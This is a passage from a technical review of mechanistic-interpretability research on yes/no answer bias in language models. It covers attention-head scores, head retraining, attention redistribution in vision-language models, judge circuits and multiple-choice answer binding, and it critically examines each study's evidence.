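The lean towards a word is b, which comes entirely from m₀. Researchers subtract the average activation before fitting truth directions, so b doesn't affect the directions they find. A truth probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 on a model with any amount of lean towards either word. Even without the subtraction, adding a constant to every activation would leave the probe's ranking unchanged.

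These equations apply only to the final state, after the rescaling that precedes the output projection. The probes read earlier layers, often with no question in the prompt, and Poulis and colleagues didn't relate their directions to the models' answers. To measure b, researchers would have to average the final state over a balanced set of yes/no prompts and multiply the result by d.

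## Attention heads that favour the word "No"

Truth probes and patching between matched prompts both miss a constant bias towards one answer word, so researchers need another way to find its source. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for it in attention heads. They proposed that some heads attend more to the word "No" in the instruction than to "Yes", whatever the question is about.

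### Reasoning problems as yes/no questions

Yu and colleagues used five sets of reasoning problems. StrategyQA already consists of yes/no questions. They added a proposed answer to the questions in MuSiQue, which require several facts, and in the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, so that "What is 1+1?" became "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" They used GPT-4 to write wrong answers for half of the questions and to turn AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, into yes/no questions. Every prompt began with an instruction to answer "Yes or No".

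The researchers tested GPT-4 and four smaller models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Qwen2-7B. In most cases precision (the share of a model's "Yes" answers that were correct) was high and recall (the share of questions with the correct answer "Yes" that the model answered correctly) was low. On MuSiQue, Mistral had a precision of 85% and a recall of 42%. Gemma was an exception on mathematics, where it answered "Yes" to roughly three-quarters of the questions.

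Mistral's low recall on GSM8K looks more like a default "No" than mistaken arithmetic. The precision and recall figures imply that it answered "Yes" to 16% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, so its responses hardly depended on the content. Mistral could solve only 13% of the problems when asked for the answer directly, so if it had compared each proposed answer with its own, it would have rejected most of the right ones, but also nearly all the wrong ones. None of the prompts asked whether an answer was incorrect, so this default could be a lean towards the word "No" or a tendency not to call answers correct.

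### Scoring a head by its attention

The negative attention score measures how much a head favours "No". Let A_Yes and A_No be the attention that a position gives to each word in the instruction. The head's score is

S = Σ (A_Yes + A_No) · ln(A_No / A_Yes),

summed over the positions after the instruction. Here is an example with three positions and made-up numbers:

| Position | A_Yes | A_No | Contribution to the score |
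|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 × ln 3 = 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 × ln 4 = 0.347 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 × ln 0.5 = −0.104 |

The score is 0.33, so this head favours "No" overall. The first factor gives little weight to positions with little attention to either word. For example, a position with attention of 0.001 on "Yes" and 0.01 on "No" would add only 0.025, even though its attention on "No" is ten times as high.

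The sum of all heads' scores correlated with the model's confidence in "No" over 1,500 questions from three of the sets. Pearson coefficients ranged from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma, so the total score accounts for about 13% to 40% of the variation in confidence. Some of that may reflect differences between the three sets, because the score is summed over positions and tends to be larger for longer questions. When Yu and colleagues added confidence in "Yes" to a regression, the relationship remained significant in three models but disappeared in Llama. The Llama result is weak evidence against a link, because the two confidences are nearly complementary and a regression can't easily separate them.

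Gemma's results show more clearly that a positive total doesn't imply that a model tends to answer "No". Its totals on the two mathematics sets were 160 and 185, even though it answered "Yes" to most of those questions.

The researchers then checked whether the same heads scored highly on different kinds of question. In each domain they kept the heads that ranked in the top 200 on at least 90% of the questions, then selected the 100 with the highest average scores. These lists overlapped by 74% to 80% across domains. Llama has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10%. If a model has a constant lean towards "No", one would expect to find heads that favour "No" regardless of the question. But the instruction was the same in every domain, so these heads may be responding to its wording or layout.

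### Retraining one head at a time

To reduce the lean, Yu and colleagues retrained the high-scoring heads in the following steps:

1. Collect questions from another dataset, HotpotQA, that the model can answer unaided. Ask whether the right answer is correct, so that the model should always say "Yes".
2. Select up to 30 heads that consistently score highly on these questions.
3. Starting with the highest-scoring head, train its query and key weights to produce "Yes" on the questions where the model had said "No". These weights determine where the head attends, while others determine what it writes.
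4. Stop training that head when its score or the model's total stops falling, or when its score drops below 0.5. Undo the change if either score is higher than before.
5. Stop the whole procedure when the model's total on held-out questions falls below the lowest total among questions it had already answered "Yes".

The table shows some results before and after retraining. The share of "Yes" answers follows from the precision, the recall and the number of questions of each kind.

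| Model and task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StrategyQA | 87.1% → 87.7% | 91.9% → 86.4% | 79.5% → 87.5% | 40% → 47% |
| Llama, MuSiQue | 72.0% → 75.7% | 85.9% → 81.5% | 55.5% → 68.3% | 32% → 42% |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 64.9% → 70.7% | 84.8% → 80.2% | 41.6% → 59.4% | 25% → 37% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 53.7% → 54.5% | 58.7% → 53.1% | 33.6% → 83.8% | 29% → 79% |
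| Mistral, GSM8K | 50.1% → 51.2% | 51.8% → 50.9% | 16.3% → 78.2% | 16% → 77% |
| Llama, MATH | 56.3% → 54.9% | 58.7% → 53.4% | 53.0% → 87.4% | 45% → 82% |

On StrategyQA and MuSiQue, retraining reduced the lean towards "No" and usually kept or improved accuracy. On mathematics, it replaced that lean with a similar or larger one towards "Yes", while accuracy stayed close to chance. Yu and colleagues also report higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but a model can raise its F1 by answering "Yes" more often. Always answering "Yes" on a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than all three retrained mathematics results in the table.

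The researchers argue that retraining did not push models towards "Yes" indiscriminately. Their breakdown of the changed answers supports this for MuSiQue but not for GSM8K. On the MuSiQue questions that Llama could confidently answer unaided, retraining changed 36% of its incorrect "No" answers to "Yes" and only 6% of its correct ones. On GSM8K the figures were 66% and 59%.

Retraining also reduced Mistral's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, on all five sets. The error fell most on MATH, from 0.353 to 0.260, and only slightly on StrategyQA, from 0.120 to 0.116. Accuracy on MATH rose by only two percentage points, so the gap there probably shrank mostly because confidence fell. The models' ability to answer open questions hardly changed.

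The new tendency extended to other words, so the retraining must have affected more than attention to the word "No". When the instruction offered "True" and "False", the retrained Llama's F1 on MATH was 0.583, compared with 0.452 for the original.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect on GSM8K without any retraining, raising recall from 34% to 72% in Llama and from 16% to 76% in Mistral. If high-scoring heads produce the default "No" on mathematics, a few examples evidently counteract most of it.

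### Does attending to "No" make a model say "No"?

A head can attend strongly to a word without making the model output it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) explains that a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the size of its vector. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that the vector's direction also matters.

Suppose a head at the last position gives 0.30 of its attention to "No" and 0.10 to "Yes". The vector it takes from "No" changes the logit difference by −0.1 per unit of attention, and the vector from "Yes" changes it by +0.5. The head's direct contribution from the two words is

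0.30 × (−0.1) + 0.10 × 0.5 = +0.02.

This head slightly favours "Yes", although its negative attention score at that position is 0.40 × ln 3 = 0.44. The published score also includes earlier positions, which can affect the answer only through later attention.

A control experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that attention can shift without a matching change in answers. When they retrained randomly chosen heads in Llama, its total score on MuSiQue fell from 200 to −957, a large shift of attention towards "Yes", but recall only fell from 55.5% to 54.7%. In Mistral the score rose from 131 to 1,405, a shift towards "No", yet the model said "Yes" to more of the right answers than before.

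Retraining the selected heads raised recall more than retraining random heads, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. However, the stopping rule depends on each head's score, so the selected and random heads may have received different amounts of training.

Even if the selected heads beat random heads in a fair comparison, that might not show that they caused the lean. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch tested a similar inference about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to select 16 heads, then steered the model by adding a direction to those heads' outputs. This worked much better than steering 16 random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to matching fine-tuning of attention weights throughout the model. When they trained just one head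 at a time, 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads worked as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The earlier *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise warns that a successful edit doesn't show that a component is necessary or the best place to intervene. The rise in "Yes" answers after retraining therefore doesn't show that the retrained heads produced the original "No".

Changing the heads' outputs without training them would be a more direct test. In their study of negated questions, Yoon and colleagues restored five heads' outputs in Gemma-3-12B to their values without the negation. This moved the balance between the original and alternative answers 21.4% of the way back, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. For the "No" heads, researchers could swap the attention weights on "Yes" and "No" at the last position and measure the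 change in the logit difference over a balanced set of questions. If these heads cause the lean, the swap should reduce or reverse it.

### The word or its place in the instruction?

The prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", even in two reworded instructions that Yu and colleagues used to test the retrained model. A head that attends to whichever option comes last would therefore get a high negative attention score even if it had no preference between the words. Attention to the last option could also explain why the retraining carried over to "True" and "False", if those prompts kept the affirmative word first.

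In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the missing control on a different task. They gave Llama-2-7B two labelled film reviews and asked it to classify a third. One head in layer 16 attended much more to the second example, and still did so when they swapped the two, so it favoured the position rather than the label.

They also searched for biased components by using the logit lens to read label scores from the outputs of attention heads and from the individual vectors that MLPs add to the residual stream. They counted a component as biased if its output strongly affected the label scores, favoured some labels over others, and changed little from one input to the next. The last condition makes this method better suited than a measure of attention to finding a constant bias.

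Switching off the biased components raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy over 12 tasks:

| Components switched off | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1% |
| MLP vectors only | 68.4% |
| Attention heads only | 69.7% |
| Both | 70.5% |

On one set of film reviews, removing either the biased attention heads or the biased MLP vectors raised accuracy from 87.2% to about 94.2%, and removing both raised it to 94.5%. Several components can therefore contribute to the same error, and removing some of them may be enough to correct it. The MLP vectors favoured "positive" over "negative" regardless of the input, and the model also predicted "positive" more often, so a search limited to attention could miss part of the cause. Many of the tasks used labels such as "positive" and "negative", however, so the results don't locate a bias towards "Yes" or "No".

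### A stronger lean when the model doesn't know

A follow-up by Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, weakens the link between attention and the lean towards "No". They compared yes/no questions with versions in which the model chose between two options that spelled out the answers. The lean was generally larger in the yes/no format, especially when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. For those questions, it was larger in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

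Many of these "No" answers seem to stand in for "I don't know". The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on yes/no questions that it lacked the knowledge to answer and whose right answer was "Yes". When they added "I don't know" as an option, the model switched away from 94% of its "No" answers but only 30% of its "Yes" answers.

The researchers also measured the negative attention score again, divided by the number of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 5.88 on questions within the model's knowledge and 5.71 on questions outside it, even though the lean was strongest on the latter. The score also matched the lean poorly across models. Mistral had a weaker lean than Qwen but a higher score on questions within each model's knowledge, 1.95 compared with 0.69.

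Asking models to reason step by step increased the lean toward "No" in most cases, but it lowered Llama's score from 5.88 to 4.65 and halved Mistral's. Supplying relevant background text reduced both the lean and the score, which Song and colleagues take as support for the attention explanation. However, both changes add tokens that may attend little to the instruction, and this alone could lower the average score.

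In another test, the prompt still contained both words but offered them as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", so the model had to answer with a letter. This usually reduced the lean towards "No" in three of the four models. Heads that copy "No" from the instruction could explain this, because the copied word would no longer be a valid answer. A bias against outputting "Yes" that arises outside those heads would explain it equally well.

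### Vision-language models that say "Yes"

Models that answer questions about images often lean towards "Yes" instead. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which passes an encoded image to a 32-layer language model. On Winoground, where the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image, the model answered "Yes" 95% of the time, although "Yes" was correct for only half of the questions.

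In layers 25 to 32, Chan and colleagues moved all attention from the system tokens to the image and the user's question, dividing it in proportion to what each already received. A split of 70% system, 20% image and 10% question would become 0%, 67% and 33%. System tokens are everything before the image, including the system message and the token that marks the start of the text. Earlier work found that they often receive over 70% of the attention while carrying little information.

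They compared this with removing the system attention without redistributing it:

| Test | Right answer is "Yes" | "Yes" answers, intact model | System attention removed | Removed and redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 75.4% |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 59.6% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 29.0% |

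Removing the system attention had almost no effect by itself, another sign that a large attention weight doesn't imply a large contribution to the answer. The effect came from redistributing that attention, perhaps because this gave the model more information from the image and the question. Redistribution also greatly amplified the image and question content in the outputs of the heads in these layers, which alone might have changed the relative probabilities of the answer words.

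Intervening in the first half of the network reduced accuracy, and intervening in layers 17 to 24 brought no consistent gain. The effect also depended on the answer format. On NaturalBench, redistribution raised the share of question pairs with both answers correct from 22% to 35% for yes/no questions, but only from 39% to 41% when the answers were "A" and "B". In one example, the model was asked whether a pizza topped with strawberries looked normal. Its answer changed from "Yes" to "No" with redistribution, although it described the topping as unusual in both explanations. These results suggest a late stage that affects the answer word more than the model's assessment of the image.

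Chan and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to "Yes" when it relies on a coarse impression of the image and the question. Redistribution did improve accuracy on tests that require attention to detail, such as Winoground, where it rose from 53.4% to 57.9%. But redistribution also reduced "Yes" answers on MME, where the model already said "Yes" too rarely, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. When the model was asked whether an object was present, redistribution helped if the absent objects were plausible for the scene and slightly hurt if they were random.

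A simple bias towards "No" could produce much of this pattern, since it would help on tests where the model answers "Yes" too often and hurt on the others. Subtracting a constant from the logit difference, chosen so that the "Yes" rates match, would show how much of the improvement came from better use of the image.

The finding may also be specific to certain models. It held in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a related model with better training. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, the same intervention increased "Yes" answers on three of five tests, and in Qwen2-VL-7B it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Chan and colleagues intervened on eight layers at a time because testing individual heads would have taken too much computation, so they did not identify any heads that favour "Yes".

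## How a judgment becomes an answer word

A model may answer "No" too often because it judges the content too harshly, or because it judges the content fairly but makes an error when turning that judgment into a word. The second explanation assumes that the network first assesses the content and then translates its assessment into the requested format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this two-step process, based on models that grade text and whose assessments often change with the answer format.

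In one example, Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The answers don't quite contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale. They could come from a single judgment that the descriptions are moderately similar, or from two different judgments.

### Tracing the same judgment in two formats

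Feldhus and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They posed each of five tasks both as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a classification.

| Dataset | What the model judges | Classification answers |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | Yes, No |
| MNLI | whether a hypothesis follows from a premise | Entailment, Neutral, Contradiction |
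| STS-B | whether two sentences are similar in meaning | Yes, No |
| RewardBench | whether a response to a user is helpful | Yes, No |
| Yelp | whether a review is positive | Yes, No |

To find the parts of the network that carry a judgment, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection along which one component's output reaches another component. For the rating format the method works as follows:

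1. Take two items with opposite correct judgments, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and put them in the same prompt template. Call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. The two must have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both and record what each attention head and MLP writes. Compute the expected rating, EV = Σ r · P(r), which weights each rating r by its probability.
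3. Calculate the gradient of EV on the corrupted prompt, which shows how a small change in each component's input would change the rating.
4. Score each edge from a sender S to a receiver R as m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R. Here m is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one.
5. Combine the scores over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest ones. These form the circuit.

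Suppose m is +1, the sender's output differs by (0.5, −0.2) between the prompts, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.1). The score is then 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so restoring this edge to its clean value should raise the expected rating by about 0.28. For edges that connect different token positions, the score also includes the attention weight between them. The gradient estimate is only accurate for small changes, but one backward pass scores every edge. Patching each edge separately would be very slow, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on CoLA.

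Like patching between matched prompts, this method misses a constant lean toward yes or no, because S_clean − S_corrupted is zero for a component that has the same effect on the answer in both prompts. The circuits therefore contain only components whose output depends on the content.

### The Latent Evaluator and the Task Formatters

To check that a circuit carries the judgment, Feldhus and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt, restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating this closed. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges closed nearly all of the gap, while restoring random edges closed almost none of it. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, and Llama on MNLI and Yelp.

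They then compared the circuits for the two formats of each task and defined three sets:

- Latent Evaluator = rating circuit ∩ classification circuit
- rating Task Formatter = rating circuit − classification circuit
- classification Task Formatter = classification circuit − rating circuit

The definitions don't guarantee the order that the names suggest. On CoLA, three attention heads in Gemma-3-12B belong to both circuits, and they are in the last three layers (45, 46 and 47). Some heads that belong to only one circuit are in layer 6. A "formatter" is whatever remains after subtraction, so it can include a head that processes the sentence slightly differently because the instruction is different.

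The MLPs fit the proposed order better. In the circuits that Feldhus and colleagues mapped in full, the shared MLPs cluster in the middle layers, and most rating-specific heads are in late layers at the position where the model answers. In the middle layers, the rating and classification circuits for STS-B overlap about as much as circuits for different tasks do, but in the final layers they overlap less than circuits for different tasks.

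The exact edges also depend on the search method. On ten pairs from MNLI, ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time, found circuits that shared only 2% to 3% of their edges with the originals. This overlap is above chance but well below the 21% to 31% on which two gradient-based methods agreed. The middle-to-late location is therefore better established than any particular list of edges.

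More fundamentally, the intersection shows only that both formats use the same components. A head could belong to both circuits and still write different vectors for a rating and a yes/no answer.

### What happens without the shared components

If the Latent Evaluator specialises in judgment, removing it should do little harm to factual knowledge. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by setting the outputs of its components to zero and comparing the damage with that from removing random sets of components of the same size. The table shows accuracy on clinical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on CREAK, which asks whether factual claims are true.

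| Model | Clinical: intact | Evaluator removed | Random set removed | CREAK: intact | Evaluator removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% | 82% | 84% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 79% | 48% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

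In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator generally did less damage than removing a random set. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because neither removal did much damage in Gemma-3-27B, and the random sets in the smaller models could include early MLPs, whose removal might severely damage a network regardless of what they normally compute.

The evidence that judgment itself collapses comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the circuit's edges one after another with values from the corrupted prompt. Accuracy on the rating tasks held up at first, then failed completely. Those values came from an item with the opposite correct judgment, so some of the failure may come from inserting a wrong judgment rather than removing the right one. Classification held up much better than rating.

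In Gemma-3-12B, the evaluator shares components with other abilities. Removing its three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on three MMLU subjects by 14 to 18 percentage points, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. But the model still completed factual sentences about as well as before (60.0% compared with 60.3%), and accuracy on CREAK fell by only 2.5 points. So these heads seem to contribute less to recalling facts than to choosing among listed options. Removing the evaluator's MLPs as well reduced recall to 49.7%, compared with 62.9% for random sets. Gemma-3-27B had a similar loss of recall, but the Qwen and Llama models lost no more than they did with random removals.

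### Moving a five-star judgment into a "No" answer

Feldhus and colleagues tested their account most directly with a method they call format transfer injection. They recorded the evaluator's activations while the model gave a good item a high rating. They then ran a classification prompt about a bad item, which the model would normally answer with "No" or another non-affirmative label, and replaced the evaluator's activations with the recorded ones. If the evaluator's components carry the judgment in a form that both rating and classification can use, the answer should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on MNLI.

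| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| MNLI | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| STS-B | 100% | 5.1% | not reported | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

*At most 26 pairs.

In Qwen2.5-7B, injecting activations from a rating prompt flipped at least 99% of the yes/no answers on MNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. The model never answered "5", so the injection did not simply carry over the rating token. This is good evidence that activations from a rating prompt can determine a yes/no answer in this model.

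The flips are weaker evidence that the injected activations act as a judgment. Every yes/no question was about the positive property (grammatical, similar, helpful, positive), so "Yes" was always the favourable answer, and an injection that merely favoured the word "Yes" would produce the same flips. Injecting activations from one-star ratings would show whether the favourable content matters, or whether activations from any rating prompt disturb the run enough to produce "Yes". Asking "Is this sentence ungrammatical?" would show whether the injection favours the word "Yes" or the favourable verdict.

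### Why do most transfers fail?

In the other four models, the injection flipped only 0.7% to 4.2% of the answers on MNLI. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the formatter. MNLI has three competing labels, so the injected judgment may spread its support among them without making any one the winner. When they applied the logit lens to late formatter components in Gemma-3-27B, the most favoured label received only about 2.7 times as much probability as the least favoured on MNLI, compared with about 19 times on STS-B. In the same model, the injection flipped 0.7% of the answers on MNLI and 96.8% on STS-B.

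The number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B flipped nearly every MNLI answer with the same three labels, and Gemma-3-27B flipped none on CoLA, which has two labels. Feldhus and colleagues add that formatters become more selective in larger models, at least on RewardBench and Yelp. The Qwen results fit this, but Gemma's don't, since its flip rate rose slightly with size on Yelp and went from about two flips in 26 pairs to one in 19 on RewardBench.

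Transfer may have succeeded in some of the cases counted as failures. In Qwen2.5-14B, the injection raised the average probability of "Yes" on STS-B from less than 0.05% to 16%, which multiplies the odds by more than 350. In Gemma-3-27B, it raised the probability from 30.5% to 78.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 8. Odds computed from averages are only approximate, but the injection apparently had a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B, which flipped 5.1% of its answers, than in Gemma-3-27B, which flipped 96.8%. Qwen2.5-14B started much further from "Yes", which could reflect either a constant lean towards "No" or a confident and correct judgment that the sentences were different.

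On MNLI, by contrast, the injection hardly moved the probabilities. The average probability of "Entailment" rose from 4.2% to 4.9% in Qwen2.5-14B and stayed at 8.0% in Gemma-3-27B. A very low starting point can't explain that, so in these cases the activations did fail to transfer.

Another explanation is that the evaluator's activations are specific to the format. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge this but favour the formatter explanation, partly because steering vectors work across tasks. They averaged the difference between favourable and unfavourable activations at the evaluator's components, then added twice that difference while the model performed another task. A vector from CoLA ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average expected rating on MNLI from 2.75 to 4.94. But both tasks used the rating format, so this result can't show that the representation is the same in the two formats.

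Steering failed across formats. A vector from yes/no answers on STS-B should have raised the ratings on STS-B, but it lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.40 to 2.74 in Gemma-3-12B. It made almost no difference in the two largest models, and in Llama it raised the average only from 3.04 to 3.47. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the rating formatter can't convert a categorical judgment into a number. But that formatter responds strongly to vectors from other rating tasks. If the shared components wrote the same judgment in both formats, a vector from yes/no prompts should have worked as well, so this result favours the rival explanation.

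Injecting complete activations from confident "Yes" answers into rating prompts did little better. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and task, it raised fewer than 7% of the low ratings to 4 or 5. This could be because five ratings compete with one another, or because the activations are specific to the yes/no format. Apart from Qwen2.5-7B, the best evidence for a common representation is that, under the logit lens, vectors from the two formats favour similar words between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network. This is a correlation, and it is weakest for MNLI. The two explanations may hold for different models, with Qwen2.5-7B closest to a shared judgment that either format can use.

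### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

Research on multiple-choice questions supports a similar division, using different methods. A model that answers with a letter has to choose an option and then find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when each step happens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using elementary and middle-school science questions with four options.

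Researchers trained linear probes to predict the model's answer from its activations at several positions after the list of options. In the middle layers, the answer was already decodable at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed "Answer: (". At the answer prompt, it became decodable only in later layers.

In the training prompts, the first option was always A, so these probes could have learned either the option's place or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, so the first option might be labeled C. Probes at the line break still identified the winning option's place but not its letter, while late-layer probes near the answer identified the new letter but not the place. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach the letter later.

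In patching experiments, Wong and colleagues copied from one prompt into another only the part of the activation that the probes read. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, and the effect became large only at the opening bracket, immediately before the letter. In another test, they copied the whole activation from the line break after each option to the option with the same content, which restored 70% to 102% of the original answer's logit advantage. Information at the earlier positions therefore influences the answer, but apparently not along the directions that the later probes found.

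Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, examined the last position of the prompt, mainly in the 32-layer Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. In questions the model answered correctly, they moved the right option, for example from A to B. Copying the layer 24 activation from one version into the other changed the model's answer to match the version it was copied from. With the logit lens, they saw the chosen letter's score rise above the others at later layers, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29.

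Attention produced most of this effect. A single head accounted for the effect at layer 24, and in the later layers one to four heads out of 32 contributed noticeably to any letter's score. The MLPs mostly raised the scores of all four letters together. If they behaved similarly on a yes/no question, they would raise the logits of both "Yes" and "No" and leave the difference between them unchanged.

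Unusual letters made the second stage easier to see. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers first favoured A, B, C and D, then switched to the actual labels at layer 29. Patching also became decisive at layer 29 instead of layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its label.

These results apply to yes/no questions only by analogy, because a yes/no question doesn't list answers to choose from. The analogy is closest when the prompt changes what "Yes" and "No" mean. If the prompt asks "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the model has to connect the judgment that the answer is correct with "No", much as it has to connect the first option in a multiple-choice question with the label Q.

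### When the verdict becomes visible

The multiple-choice results also show that a decision can influence the output before the logit lens can detect it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) measured this delay in models that judge which of two answers is better. Copying a layer's activations from another run first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the network's depth, while the lens first showed the final verdict at 91%. Copying had an effect before the lens showed the verdict in 34 of the 39 models with both measurements, although they tested only ten depths and few examples per model.

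Direct logit attribution can be misleading too. Across 41 judges, its scores correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effect of disabling each component, because about 82% of the biased effect passed through other components first.

The depth of the decision also depends on the task. When models scored a single answer against a rubric, patching changed the result only at 90% to 100% of the model's depth. This setting is closer to the ratings that Feldhus and colleagues studied, so the gap between judging and formatting may be narrower there than in comparisons of two answers.

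Jang and colleagues likewise found the judgment readable at intermediate depths, before directions tied to the meaning of the response interfere with their readout.

### A right judgment and a wrong "Yes"

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a case where the answer format seems to matter a great deal. They gave eight models 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own "Yes" or "No" was right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

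The answer format greatly affected Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, which was 26.3% when it had to say whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% when it chose between "A" and "B", each standing for one causal direction. The questions differ slightly, because only the second offers both directions for comparison. Even so, the model must have had most of the information it needed to answer correctly.

Ding and Zhang interpret the wrong answers as a return to common sense, but part of the main result could be explained equally well by a model giving the same answer every time. The correct answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of the 80 questions, so a model that always said "Yes" would score 47.5%, and one that always said "No" would score 52.5%. DeepSeek-7B scored 47.5%. Accuracy alone can't show whether it was following common sense or repeating one word, but counting its "Yes" answers would.

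Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% on others, so they may have learned something specific to that wording. Changing the activation along the probe-related direction did not flip the answers. Replacing the whole activation at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57.1% of the model's wrong answers, but layer 27 is so close to the output that the copied activation may mostly contain the other question's answer word.

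### Where a default answer could enter

If the network does form a judgment first and then translate it into an answer word, a lean can enter during translation without affecting the judgment. Suppose the judgment is a number s between −1 and 1, the expected rating is 3 + 2s, and the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is 6s − 1, where the −1 is a constant lean towards "No". For a mildly favourable judgment of s = 0.1, the expected rating is 3.2 but the logit difference is −0.4, so the model would probably answer "3" and "No", as Gemma-3-12B did for the boy at the lake. Without the lean, the logit difference would be 0.6 and the answer would be "Yes".

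The same pair of answers could also come from a model with no lean and a mildly unfavourable judgment. With s = −0.1, the expected rating is 2.8 and the logit difference is −0.6. Telling the two cases apart requires testing many items to see whether the answer switches from "No" to "Yes" at the middle of the rating scale.

Feldhus and colleagues did not measure whether the model prefers "Yes" or "No" when its judgment is neutral. Their explanation covers only how well a judgment reaches the answer word. A component that always favours "No" would not appear in the Task Formatter, so finding the formatter does not identify the source of the default.

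Other studies show that fixed preferences can arise at several stages. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured the letter A at layer 20, even when another letter was correct, but the preference had largely disappeared by layer 22, so a default visible in the middle of the network may never reach the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram found attention heads that contribute to a preference for answers based on their position. Disabling these heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%.

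The closest parallel to a default answer added in late layers is an error in counting. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that Llama models asked to count repeated words encode the correct number from the first layer. At about 85% to 93% of the network's depth, a block of MLPs then overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. Separating the words with commas prevents the error in Llama-3.2-3B, but Llama-3.2-1B still tends to answer "8" with or without commas.

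## Reading the judgment when the question is negated

If a model forms a judgment before it chooses an answer word, a probe should recover that judgment even when the question is about the opposite property. In the closest test of this so far, Jang and colleagues asked models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers, and looked for one readout that works for both questions.

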